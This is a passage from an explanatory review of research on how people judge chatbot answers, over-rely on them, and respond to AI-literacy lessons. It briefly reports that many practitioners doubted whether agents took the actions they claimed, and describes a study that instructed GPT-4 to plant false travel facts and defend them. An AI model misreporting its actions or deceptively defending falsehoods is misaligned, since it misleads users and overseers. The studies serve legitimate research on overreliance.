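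About a third of respondents also said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% said they approved them by default. These are self-reports, so people may be less careful than they say. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected. A long run of harmless requests is some evidence that an agent is safe, but it is weak evidence about a command the agent has not tried before.

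### Claimed and demonstrated understanding

Salerno and colleagues also asked practitioners how well they understood their agents' behaviour. In the survey, 73.0% claimed full understanding, 24.3% partial understanding and 0.9% none, with the rest unsure. Yet almost half of the 18 interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. This gap does not prove that the survey respondents were overconfident, because the interviewees were different people and an interview gives people time to notice what they can't explain. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Someone like that might still report full understanding in a survey if they thought the question was about the output.

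In the same survey, 62.6% of the 115 respondents said they had doubted whether an agent had taken the actions it claimed. At least 41 people must have both claimed full understanding and had such doubts. These answers can be consistent, because a person who knows that a model generates its progress reports in the same way as its other text has good reason to doubt them.

The survey relied on self-assessment, but Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, tested what programmers could explain. In March 2026, they gave ten experienced developers up to two and a quarter hours to add features to an unfamiliar web application, using GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured progress with 136 automated tests. After each task, the developers explained how they had approached it and how their solution worked. Three language models graded the explanations, comparing each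 account of the solution with the submitted code. The maximum score over the first two tasks was 14.

Eight of the ten developers were in the same half of the group, top or bottom, for both performance and understanding. Of the other two, one passed 112 tests but scored 0 for understanding, and told the researchers, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." The other passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding.

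The developer who passed 112 tests had an unusually good outside check. The researchers had written the tests, and developers could run them at any time and had to pass each task before starting the next. With tests like these, a person can accept or reject the tested behaviour of an agent's work without understanding the work itself. In most jobs, someone has to write the tests first, which requires knowing what could go wrong. A developer who can't explain the code will also struggle to judge which parts need retesting after a change.

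This developer asked the agent to check its own work in 29.5% of prompts, a higher rate than any group the researchers sorted the other nine into. The five developers with the lowest understanding scores made such requests in 21.9% of their prompts, and the other five in 15.2%. Without this developer, the gap shrinks from 6.7 percentage points to 4.8, and even that could be chance with so few people. Asking an agent to check itself is only a partial check, like the cook's second request to the chatbot.

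### Linking a belief to a missed error

Logs and recordings show which checks people choose for themselves, which most experiments do not. An experimenter who asks people whether an answer is right has already told them to judge it. The records suggest that people often carry on without comment, leave when an answer disappoints them, or try out a program instead of reading it. An experiment that offers only "accept" and "reject" would miss these behaviors.

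Chat logs usually don't come with a list of the chatbot's errors, so Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted some in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. In their laboratory study, 77 people used GPT-4 for three tasks while software recorded their clicks, scrolling and pasting. For one task, planning a trip to Copenhagen, the researchers instructed the chatbot to give 20 false facts, such as wrong admission prices, and then counted how many ended up in each person's plan. People who kept many of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the pasted text.

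The chatbot also had instructions to defend its false claims, so questioning it could not expose them. In a task ranking survival equipment, some participants who relied heavily on the chatbot paused, questioned it and then accepted its answer. They may have believed that a repeated answer must be true, or they may have been short of time, since each task had a 15-minute limit. The researchers asked participants about trust and strategy but did not test whether they expected a second answer to differ.

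Even a study that recorded both beliefs and missed errors could mislead. Suppose researchers observe 100 novices and 100 experts, and that many more novices than experts think a chatbot looks up its answers. Suppose also that novices miss 40% of errors and experts 10%, whatever they believe:

| | Believe the chatbot looks up answers | Do not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 80 people, who miss 40% of errors | 20 people, who miss 40% of errors |
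| Experts | 20 people, who miss 10% of errors | 80 people, who miss 10% of errors |
| Everyone | 100 people, who miss 34% of errors | 100 people, who miss 16% of errors |

Users who believe the chatbot looks things up miss more than twice as many errors as the others, although in this example the belief has no effect. Comparing novices only with novices would reveal this, but real users also differ in how rushed they are, how much they care about the task and what they check elsewhere, and logs record little of that. Missing errors could also cause the belief, because a person who never notices an error has no reason to doubt that the chatbot looks things up. To isolate the effect of a belief, researchers have to change it in a randomly chosen group of users and then compare how many errors that group and the other users miss.

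## Experiments on how people judge a model's reliability

Chat logs rarely show which of a chatbot's answers were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can choose questions whose answers they know, show people a model's answers and compare people's confidence in them with how often the model was right. Most of these experiments show only one answer to each question, so they test how well people can judge a model from a single run.

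### Two ways for confidence to go wrong

Suppose a chatbot scales ten recipes and gets six right. One cook gives each recipe a 60% chance of being right. Another gives each of the six right recipes a 95% chance of being right and each of the four wrong ones an 85% chance.

| | Cook who always says 60% | Cook who says 95% or 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the six right recipes | 60% | 95% |
| Confidence in the four wrong recipes | 60% | 85% |
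| Calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0.37 |
| Discrimination (1 is best, 0.5 is chance) | 0.5 | 1 |

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of right answers. To measure the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence. They take the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, then weight it by the number of answers there:

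ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |average confidence in bin m − share right in bin m|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. The cook who always says 60% has one bin, and 60% of the recipes in it are right, so her error is zero. The other cook's error is 0.6 × |0.95 − 1| + 0.4 × |0.85 − 0|, or 0.37.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

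The cook who always says 60% knows that four recipes in ten will fail, but she doesn't know which four, so she can only check all or none. The other cook badly overrates the chatbot, but she could still catch every error by checking the four recipes she is less sure of.

### Judging an answer from its explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) applied both measures to three models and to people who read the models' answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice exam questions, while GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its usual explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

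The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which participants never saw. For exam questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the letter of its chosen answer. If that probability was 46%, sampling at temperature 1 would select the same letter in about 46% of runs. Confidence on these questions therefore also indicates how consistent the model's answers would be. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

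The table gives the results, including those of a second experiment in which the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| People, usual explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| People, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **Discrimination (AUC)** | | | |
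| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People, usual explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the differences between people and models on these two measures the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. On exam questions, people were mostly overconfident. On trivia, their calibration was nearly as good as the model's, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With all three models, people were more confident in the right answer than the wrong one in only about 60 of every 100 pairs.

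The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made some sets unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a large sample of trivia right but only 63% of the experimental set, so participants who expected its normal accuracy would have looked overconfident. This drop in accuracy can't explain why participants had their largest calibration error with PaLM2, which got about half the questions right in both the full set and the experimental one.

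Self-rated expertise made no detectable difference. With GPT-3.5, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for everyone else. The participants were members of the public rating themselves, so the result doesn't show how a physicist would judge answers about physics.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment, 179 people saw responses in which the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

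People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they didn't get better at spotting the wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and how sure the model was. Similarly, a cook may feel surer about a baking time after reading three paragraphs on the chemistry of baking, even if nothing in them helps show whether the time is right.

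Expressions of doubt lowered people's confidence, as the researchers intended. But the instruction to sound unsure also changed the content of some explanations. In one physics example where the correct answer was A, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was not sure the answer was A, gave a reason, and then concluded that the correct answer was D. Someone who lost confidence after reading this could have been reacting to the contradiction as much as to the words "not sure".

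To estimate the benefit of wording that matches a model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of answers where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" for 65% to 75%, and "sure" for anything higher. Both gaps narrowed, as the table shows. However, no participant used a system whose wording always matched, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, people's AUC with GPT-3.5 was 0.65 and their calibration error was 0.20, so the improvement was smaller.

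Matched wording also passes on the model's mistakes. If a model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, it will tend to repeat that answer on most runs, and an accurate statement of its confidence will be "I am sure". The cook would then get the wrong baking time and a reason to trust it.

In the exam experiments, wording matched to the model's confidence helped participants judge its reliability but did not improve their own answers, because those who suspected an error lacked the knowledge to correct it. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. In ordinary use, a person who suspected an error could check a textbook.

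### Conversational manner

A conversational manner, like length, can raise trust in an answer without adding evidence. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested this with 477 people, who thought they were helping to try out a new health assistant. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment for Penn State University in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Each participant sent the chatbot one ready-made question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People who got a highly conversational reply found the information more credible than those who got a less conversational one.

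The researchers also varied whether people could check the reply. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to see whether evidence supported the reply, some had to click it, and the rest had neither the icon nor the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half did so when clicking was optional. Those who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, in which case comparing them with people who ignored the button overstates its effect.

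Every reply in the experiment was wrong, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. A button that made people doubt all health advice equally would have looked just as successful, but it would lead them to rely too little on a chatbot that is usually right. To find out whether checking helps people tell correct replies from wrong ones, researchers would need to include correct replies too.

### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

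*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on how AI advice affects whether people choose not to answer a question. Participants were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could answer, leave the question blank or write "I don't know".

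The researchers chose details that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so that following its advice would not be a sensible way to save effort. In the first experiment, people left the answer blank or said they didn't know 36% of the time when they had no AI, compared with 6% when they could ask it. In a repeat with recorded advice, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The remaining experiments added money. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining:

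| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Experiment 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Experiment 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Experiment 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Experiment 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Experiment 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

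Experiment 4 displayed the advice automatically instead of on request, and the pattern hardly changed. People with AI got fewer answers right than people without it, so the advice must have changed some answers that would have been right, as well as prompting answers to questions people would have left blank. In experiment 2, average confidence with no money at stake was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

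When no money was at stake, a wrong guess cost nothing, so answering was not in itself a mistake. With money at stake, answering paid off only if the chance of being right was above 50%. Judging from the averages in experiment 2, people without AI lost about 7 cents over the six questions and people with AI lost about 38 cents. Money made people more careful. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and more of their answers were right, but they still rarely declined to answer.

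Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough. Their experiments didn't compare fluent advice with clumsy advice, so they don't establish that fluency was the cause. The researchers leave open the possibility that people trusted the AI, or found it easier to copy an answer than to think of one.

From the repeat onwards, each person who received advice saw only one of three recorded answers, chosen at random, and so missed a useful warning. The three answers conflicted on all six questions, so anyone who saw two would have known that at least one was wrong. For example, when asked which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, the model had answered a boar, a crocodile and a wolf on different occasions. The three answers are a small selection from many runs, so they don't measure how often the model's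 answers varied.

These results describe how people respond to bad advice and do not measure how often chatbots give it. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, these newer models were often right, although all three failed a question about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. The researchers did not test whether people would decline as rarely if the advice were usually right.

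### From one answer to other questions

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people decide what else to ask a model after seeing a few of its answers. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and reasoning puzzles.

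For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A right answer about a television sitcom, for instance, is unlikely to affect beliefs about the model's ability at arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would lead people to change their estimate, and collected more judgements on those. On 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

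Reacting more strongly to errors than to successes resembles algorithm aversion, but it can also be reasonable. Someone who expects a model to get 70% of questions right should be more surprised by an error than by a success. For her revisions to balance out on average, she has to lower her estimate after an error by about 2.3 times (0.7 / 0.3) as much as she raises it after a success. The 46% and 32% figures measure how often people revise their estimates, not by how much, so they don't show whether people overreact.

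People make mistakes when they assume that a model's abilities are related in the way a person's are. In one example, people saw Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, solve a problem about income and saving and became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. In another, the model correctly tracked one football player's position after a series of swaps but failed on an almost identical question about another player.

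The same uneven abilities can also lead users to dismiss a model. A user who saw the arithmetic error first might have concluded that the model was useless for economics, although it could solve the problem about saving. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this reasoning in people's predictions. A right answer to an easy question about colour barely affected beliefs about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer made people more likely to revise them. With a stochastic system, the user would be judging a whole subject by one error that might not recur if the question were asked again.

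### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues argue that a better model can perform worse on the questions people choose for it. They imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the more basic single-variable calculus. Suppose a user correctly trusts the first model only with arithmetic but wrongly trusts the second with all three subjects. If she divides each model's questions equally among the subjects she trusts it with, the weaker model gets them all right and the stronger one gets only two-thirds right.

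To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's confidence fitted each model's performance:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's confidence that it will answer correctly, and α is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. Using the model is worthwhile when b is greater than α × (1 − b), which means when b is above α / (1 + α). In the assembly-line game by Bansal and colleagues, people gained 4 cents or lost 16, so α was 4 and the threshold was 80%. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1:

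| Confidence needed to use the model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models tested when right and wrong answers mattered equally, and it still scored best at 90%. At 99%, it scored worst, below even Alpaca, a small and much weaker model.

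The reversal in these figures is small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. A score near 0.38 means their confidence on those questions was a little over 60%, and it was nearly as high for Alpaca. Someone who required 99% confidence would not use a model she thought had a 60% chance of being right, so the scores don't directly show people choosing GPT-4 for the wrong tasks. The confidence figures also came from BERT's predictions on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and no participant assigned work to any of these models.

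The argument does not depend on the size of that reversal. An overseer needs the model to be accurate on the tasks she delegates, and a higher average score doesn't guarantee that. A cook who switches to a newer chatbot because it writes excellent menus may also start trusting its baking times, even if those are no better than before.

### Comparing answers to the same question

None of these experiments let people see how a model's answer changed on a second run. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, had 2,976 people compare answers to the same request. The researchers used one of three small open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B or Mistral 7B) to generate ten answers to each of 50 questions about short stories and 50 real chatbot requests. For each of five requests, participants rated how similar two answers were in meaning on a six-point scale.

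Developers often estimate consistency with software that compares several answers and scores their similarity. Some measures count shared words, so they score "Use 500 g of flour" as closer to "Use 400 g of flour" than to "You need half a kilo of flour", which means the same thing. Other measures convert each sentence into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, then compare the lists.

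The researchers tested four automatic measures against people's ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The overall correlations were between 0.71 and 0.75. The best measure overall, the Universal Sentence Encoder, compares representations of meaning. Its results varied by model and by kind of request:

| Model | Questions about stories | Real chatbot requests |
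|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Llama | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Mistral | 0.53 | 0.51 |

As a rough guide, if both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.75 would mean that software and people agreed about 78% of the time on which of two pairs was more alike. A correlation of 0.51 would mean about 68% agreement, compared with 50% from guessing. Even a perfect measure would have a correlation below 1, because each human rating averaged only a few people's scores.

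Wu and colleagues then calculated a consistency score for each answer, its average similarity to the other nine. The best correlation between this score and people's ratings was 0.80. A combination of 16 figures based on the model's token scores and probabilities did about as well as the Universal Sentence Encoder, and calculating it doesn't require generating other answers. A correlation of 0.80 is high enough to help a developer rank many answers, but a user shown a consistency score beside one answer could still often disagree with it.

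Even if such a score agreed with people's ratings, it would not measure accuracy, which Wu and colleagues treat as a separate property. Ratings of overall similarity may also miss an important difference. For example, a person could reasonably rate two long recipes as very similar if they differ only in the amount of flour, even though one of them will fail.

### Trust in an answer and expectations about the next

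Wu and colleagues came closest to studying beliefs about variability, but they measured how people perceive a difference they have already seen, not whether they expect one. The other experiments measured trust in single answers or what people inferred from them:

| Study | What people judged | Answers seen per question |
|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Whether the answer was right | One |
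| Liao and Sundar, described by McVerry | How credible the chatbot's information was | One |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Whether to answer, and how sure they were | One at most |
| Vafa and colleagues | Whether the model would get another question right | One |
| Wu and colleagues | How similar two answers were | Two |

How much a person trusts one answer doesn't show what they expect from a second run. A cook who is 95% sure of a recipe may think the chatbot always gives that recipe, or that it gives many different ones and nearly all of them work. A cook who distrusts the recipe may expect the same mistake again or a different answer every time.

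Researchers could use the exam questions from Steyvers and colleagues to measure how consistent people expect a model's answers to be. After reading one answer, participants would predict how many of ten further runs would choose the same letter. Because the model's probability for each letter is known, researchers could compare each prediction with the expected number of matches. If people predicted nine or ten matches when the model's probability for that letter was 46%, they would be overestimating its consistency, whether or not the answer they had read was right.

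## Experiments that try to correct users' beliefs

A person could know that a chatbot's answers vary and still not notice when one is wrong. Researchers have used videos, texts and workshops to try to change users' beliefs and test whether more accurate beliefs help them catch errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest correcting misconceptions as part of AI literacy, knowing how AI works, where it fails and how to use it well. They also want simple summaries of how well each system performs, since most people can't interpret a benchmark score of 85%.

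A lesson meant to correct users' beliefs about an AI system can have three separate effects. It can add to what they know, change how much they trust the system, or help them tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives a cook 100 recipes, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and she accepts 90% of each kind. One lesson makes her suspicious of all the recipes, so she accepts only 60% of each kind. Another teaches her where the errors usually are, so she still accepts 90% of the right recipes but only 40% of the wrong ones.

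| | Wrong recipes rejected (of 20) | Right recipes rejected (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 2 | 8 |
| After the lesson that lowers her trust | 8 | 32 |
| After the lesson on where errors occur | 12 | 8 |

Both lessons reduce overreliance, but the first also makes her throw away 24 more good recipes. She might do equally well on a quiz about chatbots after either lesson.

### Videos about what a language model is

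In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's beliefs about language models with videos of less than five minutes. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text. Another presented them as tools and described what they are good for. The third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

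The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other three groups. It increased belief in cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering (5.00 versus 4.47) and in emotional ones such as having intentions (2.15 versus 1.62), but not in bodily ones.

The companion video increased belief in the models' mental abilities the most, but people who watched it trusted the models' outputs least, at 4.31 out of 7. People who watched the tool video trusted them most, at 4.77.

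In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight factual questions, each with two options, with help from a fictitious system called Theta. GPT-4o had written Theta's answers and explanations in advance. Half of the answers were right, and half of the explanations contradicted themselves, with right and wrong answers each paired with both kinds of explanation. In one explanation, GPT-4o first wrote that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and later wrote that diving there was banned. The researchers adapted the task from Kim and colleagues, who had already studied such contradictions.

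The companion video again increased belief in mental capacities, but the videos had no detectable effect on overall reliance. In all four groups, participants chose the same answer as Theta between 74% and 77% of the time. Theta's explanations had a much larger effect. Chen and colleagues found that participants agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself.

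The machine video did have a narrower effect. People who watched it agreed with contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with about 64% in the other groups. They still agreed with consistent answers 87% of the time, so the video had not made them suspicious of every answer.

Participants who spotted a contradiction could not conclude that the answer was wrong, because half of the contradictory answers were right. Rejecting all of them would have been no more accurate than accepting all of them. Participants agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures imply that they answered about 45% of the questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer from memory. The machine video may have led people to read more carefully,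 but agreement rates alone can't show that it made them more accurate.

### Teaching how a model produces text

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gave people a more detailed lesson by letting them experiment on a model's internal calculations. A language model processes a prompt in a series of stages called layers. The PatchLens website shows which token the calculation is closest to at each layer, and users can drag part of the calculation from one prompt into another. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model predicts "Rome". If the user drags in part of the calculation for the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model predicts "Paris".

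The researchers recruited 61 people with no formal background in AI and randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, an existing teaching website. Transformer Explainer shows the parts of GPT-2, a small early language model, and lets users change its sampling settings. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions. Two of them tested beliefs about where true and false statements come from:

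| Question, about a chatbot that can't search the web | Correct answer | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it confidently state something false, such as a court case that doesn't exist? | It predicted likely text, as it does when it produces true statements. | It retrieved the wrong entry from a database; it repeated a falsehood from its training data; it had a temporary glitch. |
| What did it do when its answer was right? | It generated text from learned patterns, and the text matched a fact. | It looked up the answer; it found the closest stored question; it applied memorised facts and rules. |

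The wrong options include the database and glitch beliefs that Shoufan and Esmaeil found among engineering students.

The PatchLens group averaged 7.4 correct answers out of 13, and the Transformer Explainer group averaged 8.7. This difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ranged from 2.8 fewer correct answers for PatchLens to 0.3 more. The PatchLens group did slightly better on the question about false statements, by less than 5 percentage points, and worse on the question about right answers. One question per topic is not enough to show that either tool taught that topic better.

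Nobody took the quiz before using a website, and no group went without a lesson, so the results don't show how much anyone learned. Lincroft and colleagues cite earlier research with mixed results. Cho and colleagues found that people who used Transformer Explainer answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who used blog posts or videos. But when Zhao and colleagues tested an interactive lesson on language models, scores fell in every group, including the one that had no lesson.

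Lincroft and colleagues did not test whether participants could detect errors in a chatbot's answers, and knowing how the model works might not be enough to detect them. A cook who correctly answers the quiz question about false statements knows that the model produces "500 g" and "400 g" by the same process, but she still has to find out which amount the recipe needs. None of the 13 questions covered whether the same request could get a different answer next time, although one of the two websites let people adjust the sampling.

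### A text that made students more cautious

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) measured errors. In October 2024, they randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The longer text explained that ChatGPT predicts the next token, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave tips for using it. The shorter one only introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. Students spent about four minutes on the longer text and one minute on the shorter one.

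All the students then worked on eight mathematics puzzles, each with a solution from GPT-4o. Four of the solutions were wrong. Students could accept each solution or reject it and choose another answer.

| | Longer text | Shorter text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong solutions | 49% | 56% |
| Rejected right solutions | 37% | 19% |
| Made the right choice to accept or reject | 57% | 63% |

Students who read the longer text reported learning more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. But they rejected nearly twice as many correct solutions, a statistically significant difference. They also accepted fewer wrong solutions, though this difference was not significant. With so few students, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13.

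Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains the result, because such an aversion should have made students reject more wrong solutions as well as more correct ones. But students did reject slightly more wrong solutions, and the sample is too small to rule out a larger effect. The pattern looks more like general suspicion than an improved ability to spot errors.

Even when students rejected a wrong solution, they often failed to solve the puzzle, choosing the right answer in only 22 of 69 cases.

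Some earlier texts had worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, and another by Chiang and Yin in which a short warning reduced overreliance. Chiang and Yin warned people that the AI did worse on data unlike its training data, which gave them a clue about when to be careful. A general call for scepticism may help less. Peters and Scharlau asked people to be sceptical of an AI's advice on classifying images, and made the advice worse as the experiment went on. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from the German research programme TRR 318, reports that asking for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to harm it.

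### Practice in checking answers

People may need to practise checking answers as well as learn why it matters. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils in grades 8 and 9 at a French school, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils then practised on other topics by predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and revising the prompt if necessary.

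Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils did not know that half of these prompts lacked information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested prompt when it lacked information | 52% | 67% |
| Used the suggested prompt when it was complete | 74% | 79% |
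| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group was significantly less likely to use the incomplete prompts, but the groups did not differ reliably in their use of the complete ones. Workshop pupils' judgements of whether an answer was correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt. Pupils without the workshop scored about 4 points lower when they replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they kept it, but workshop pupils showed no such drop.

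This is better evidence of selective checking than the Estonian experiment provides, but the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable and had no measure of the pupils' earlier ability in science. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Because the workshop combined explanation with practice, the results don't show whether the pupils' beliefs or their habits explain the difference. The pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking predicted neither how they used the chatbot nor how well they scored.

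The errors in this study also had a cause that pupils could find in the prompt, such as a missing water temperature, which they could then supply. A complete prompt can still produce a wrong answer if sampling selects the wrong token, and pupils can't detect that error by inspecting the prompt. Checking the answer against outside sources could catch it, but Clerc and colleagues did not teach or test such checks.

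### AI literacy and accuracy

Other researchers measure people's existing AI literacy. Puppart and Aru cite a study of clinicians by Jacobs and colleagues. Clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were extremely familiar with it. To interpret this difference, researchers need to separate right recommendations from wrong ones.

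*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) studied 199 people who answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot's first answer was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. The researchers had sampled the model repeatedly at temperature 0.7 to get both a right and a wrong answer to each question, so participants who saw a wrong answer were seeing one output of a model that could also answer correctly. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or consult other AI systems. At the end, they rated their familiarity with seven topics related to AI and chatbots, and the researchers used these ratings to score their chatbot literacy.

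When the chatbot was wrong, people with higher literacy scores were more likely to answer correctly. Scoring one standard deviation higher in literacy multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.5, which would raise a 20% chance to 27%. When the chatbot was right, literacy made no detectable difference, so more literate users were not rejecting good answers more often.

It is less clear how literacy helped. Literate users were neither significantly less likely to agree with wrong answers nor significantly more likely to consult other sources. Each question had four options, so users who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer still had three to choose from. Literate users may have been better at finding the right one, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference in agreement. Literate users could also have had other advantages, since the researchers did not assign literacy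 at random.

People who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues found that people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot avoided more of its errors but also rejected more of its right answers. Raising or lowering trust across the board would therefore reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

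### Literacy and overconfidence

AI literacy may also make people overrate their own performance, and people who think they have done well have little reason to check again. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people at all skill levels overestimated how well they had performed with ChatGPT, and AI-literate users overestimated the most.

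Lessons can similarly affect how well informed people feel. The PatchLens group rated its ability to explain the material at 3.5 out of 5, slightly above the Transformer Explainer group's 3.3, but got 57% of the quiz questions right, compared with the other group's 67%. Watching any of the videos by Chen and colleagues made people more confident in their ratings of models' mental capacities (4.95 out of 7, against 4.47 without a video), although the videos taken together did not significantly change the ratings themselves. Users of Kulesza and colleagues' internet radio had also grown more confident in their understanding without improving it.

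These measures cover three kinds of confidence: in one's results, one's knowledge and one's opinion of AI. None of them shows that the most confident people missed more of a chatbot's errors.

### Trained doctors and wrong advice

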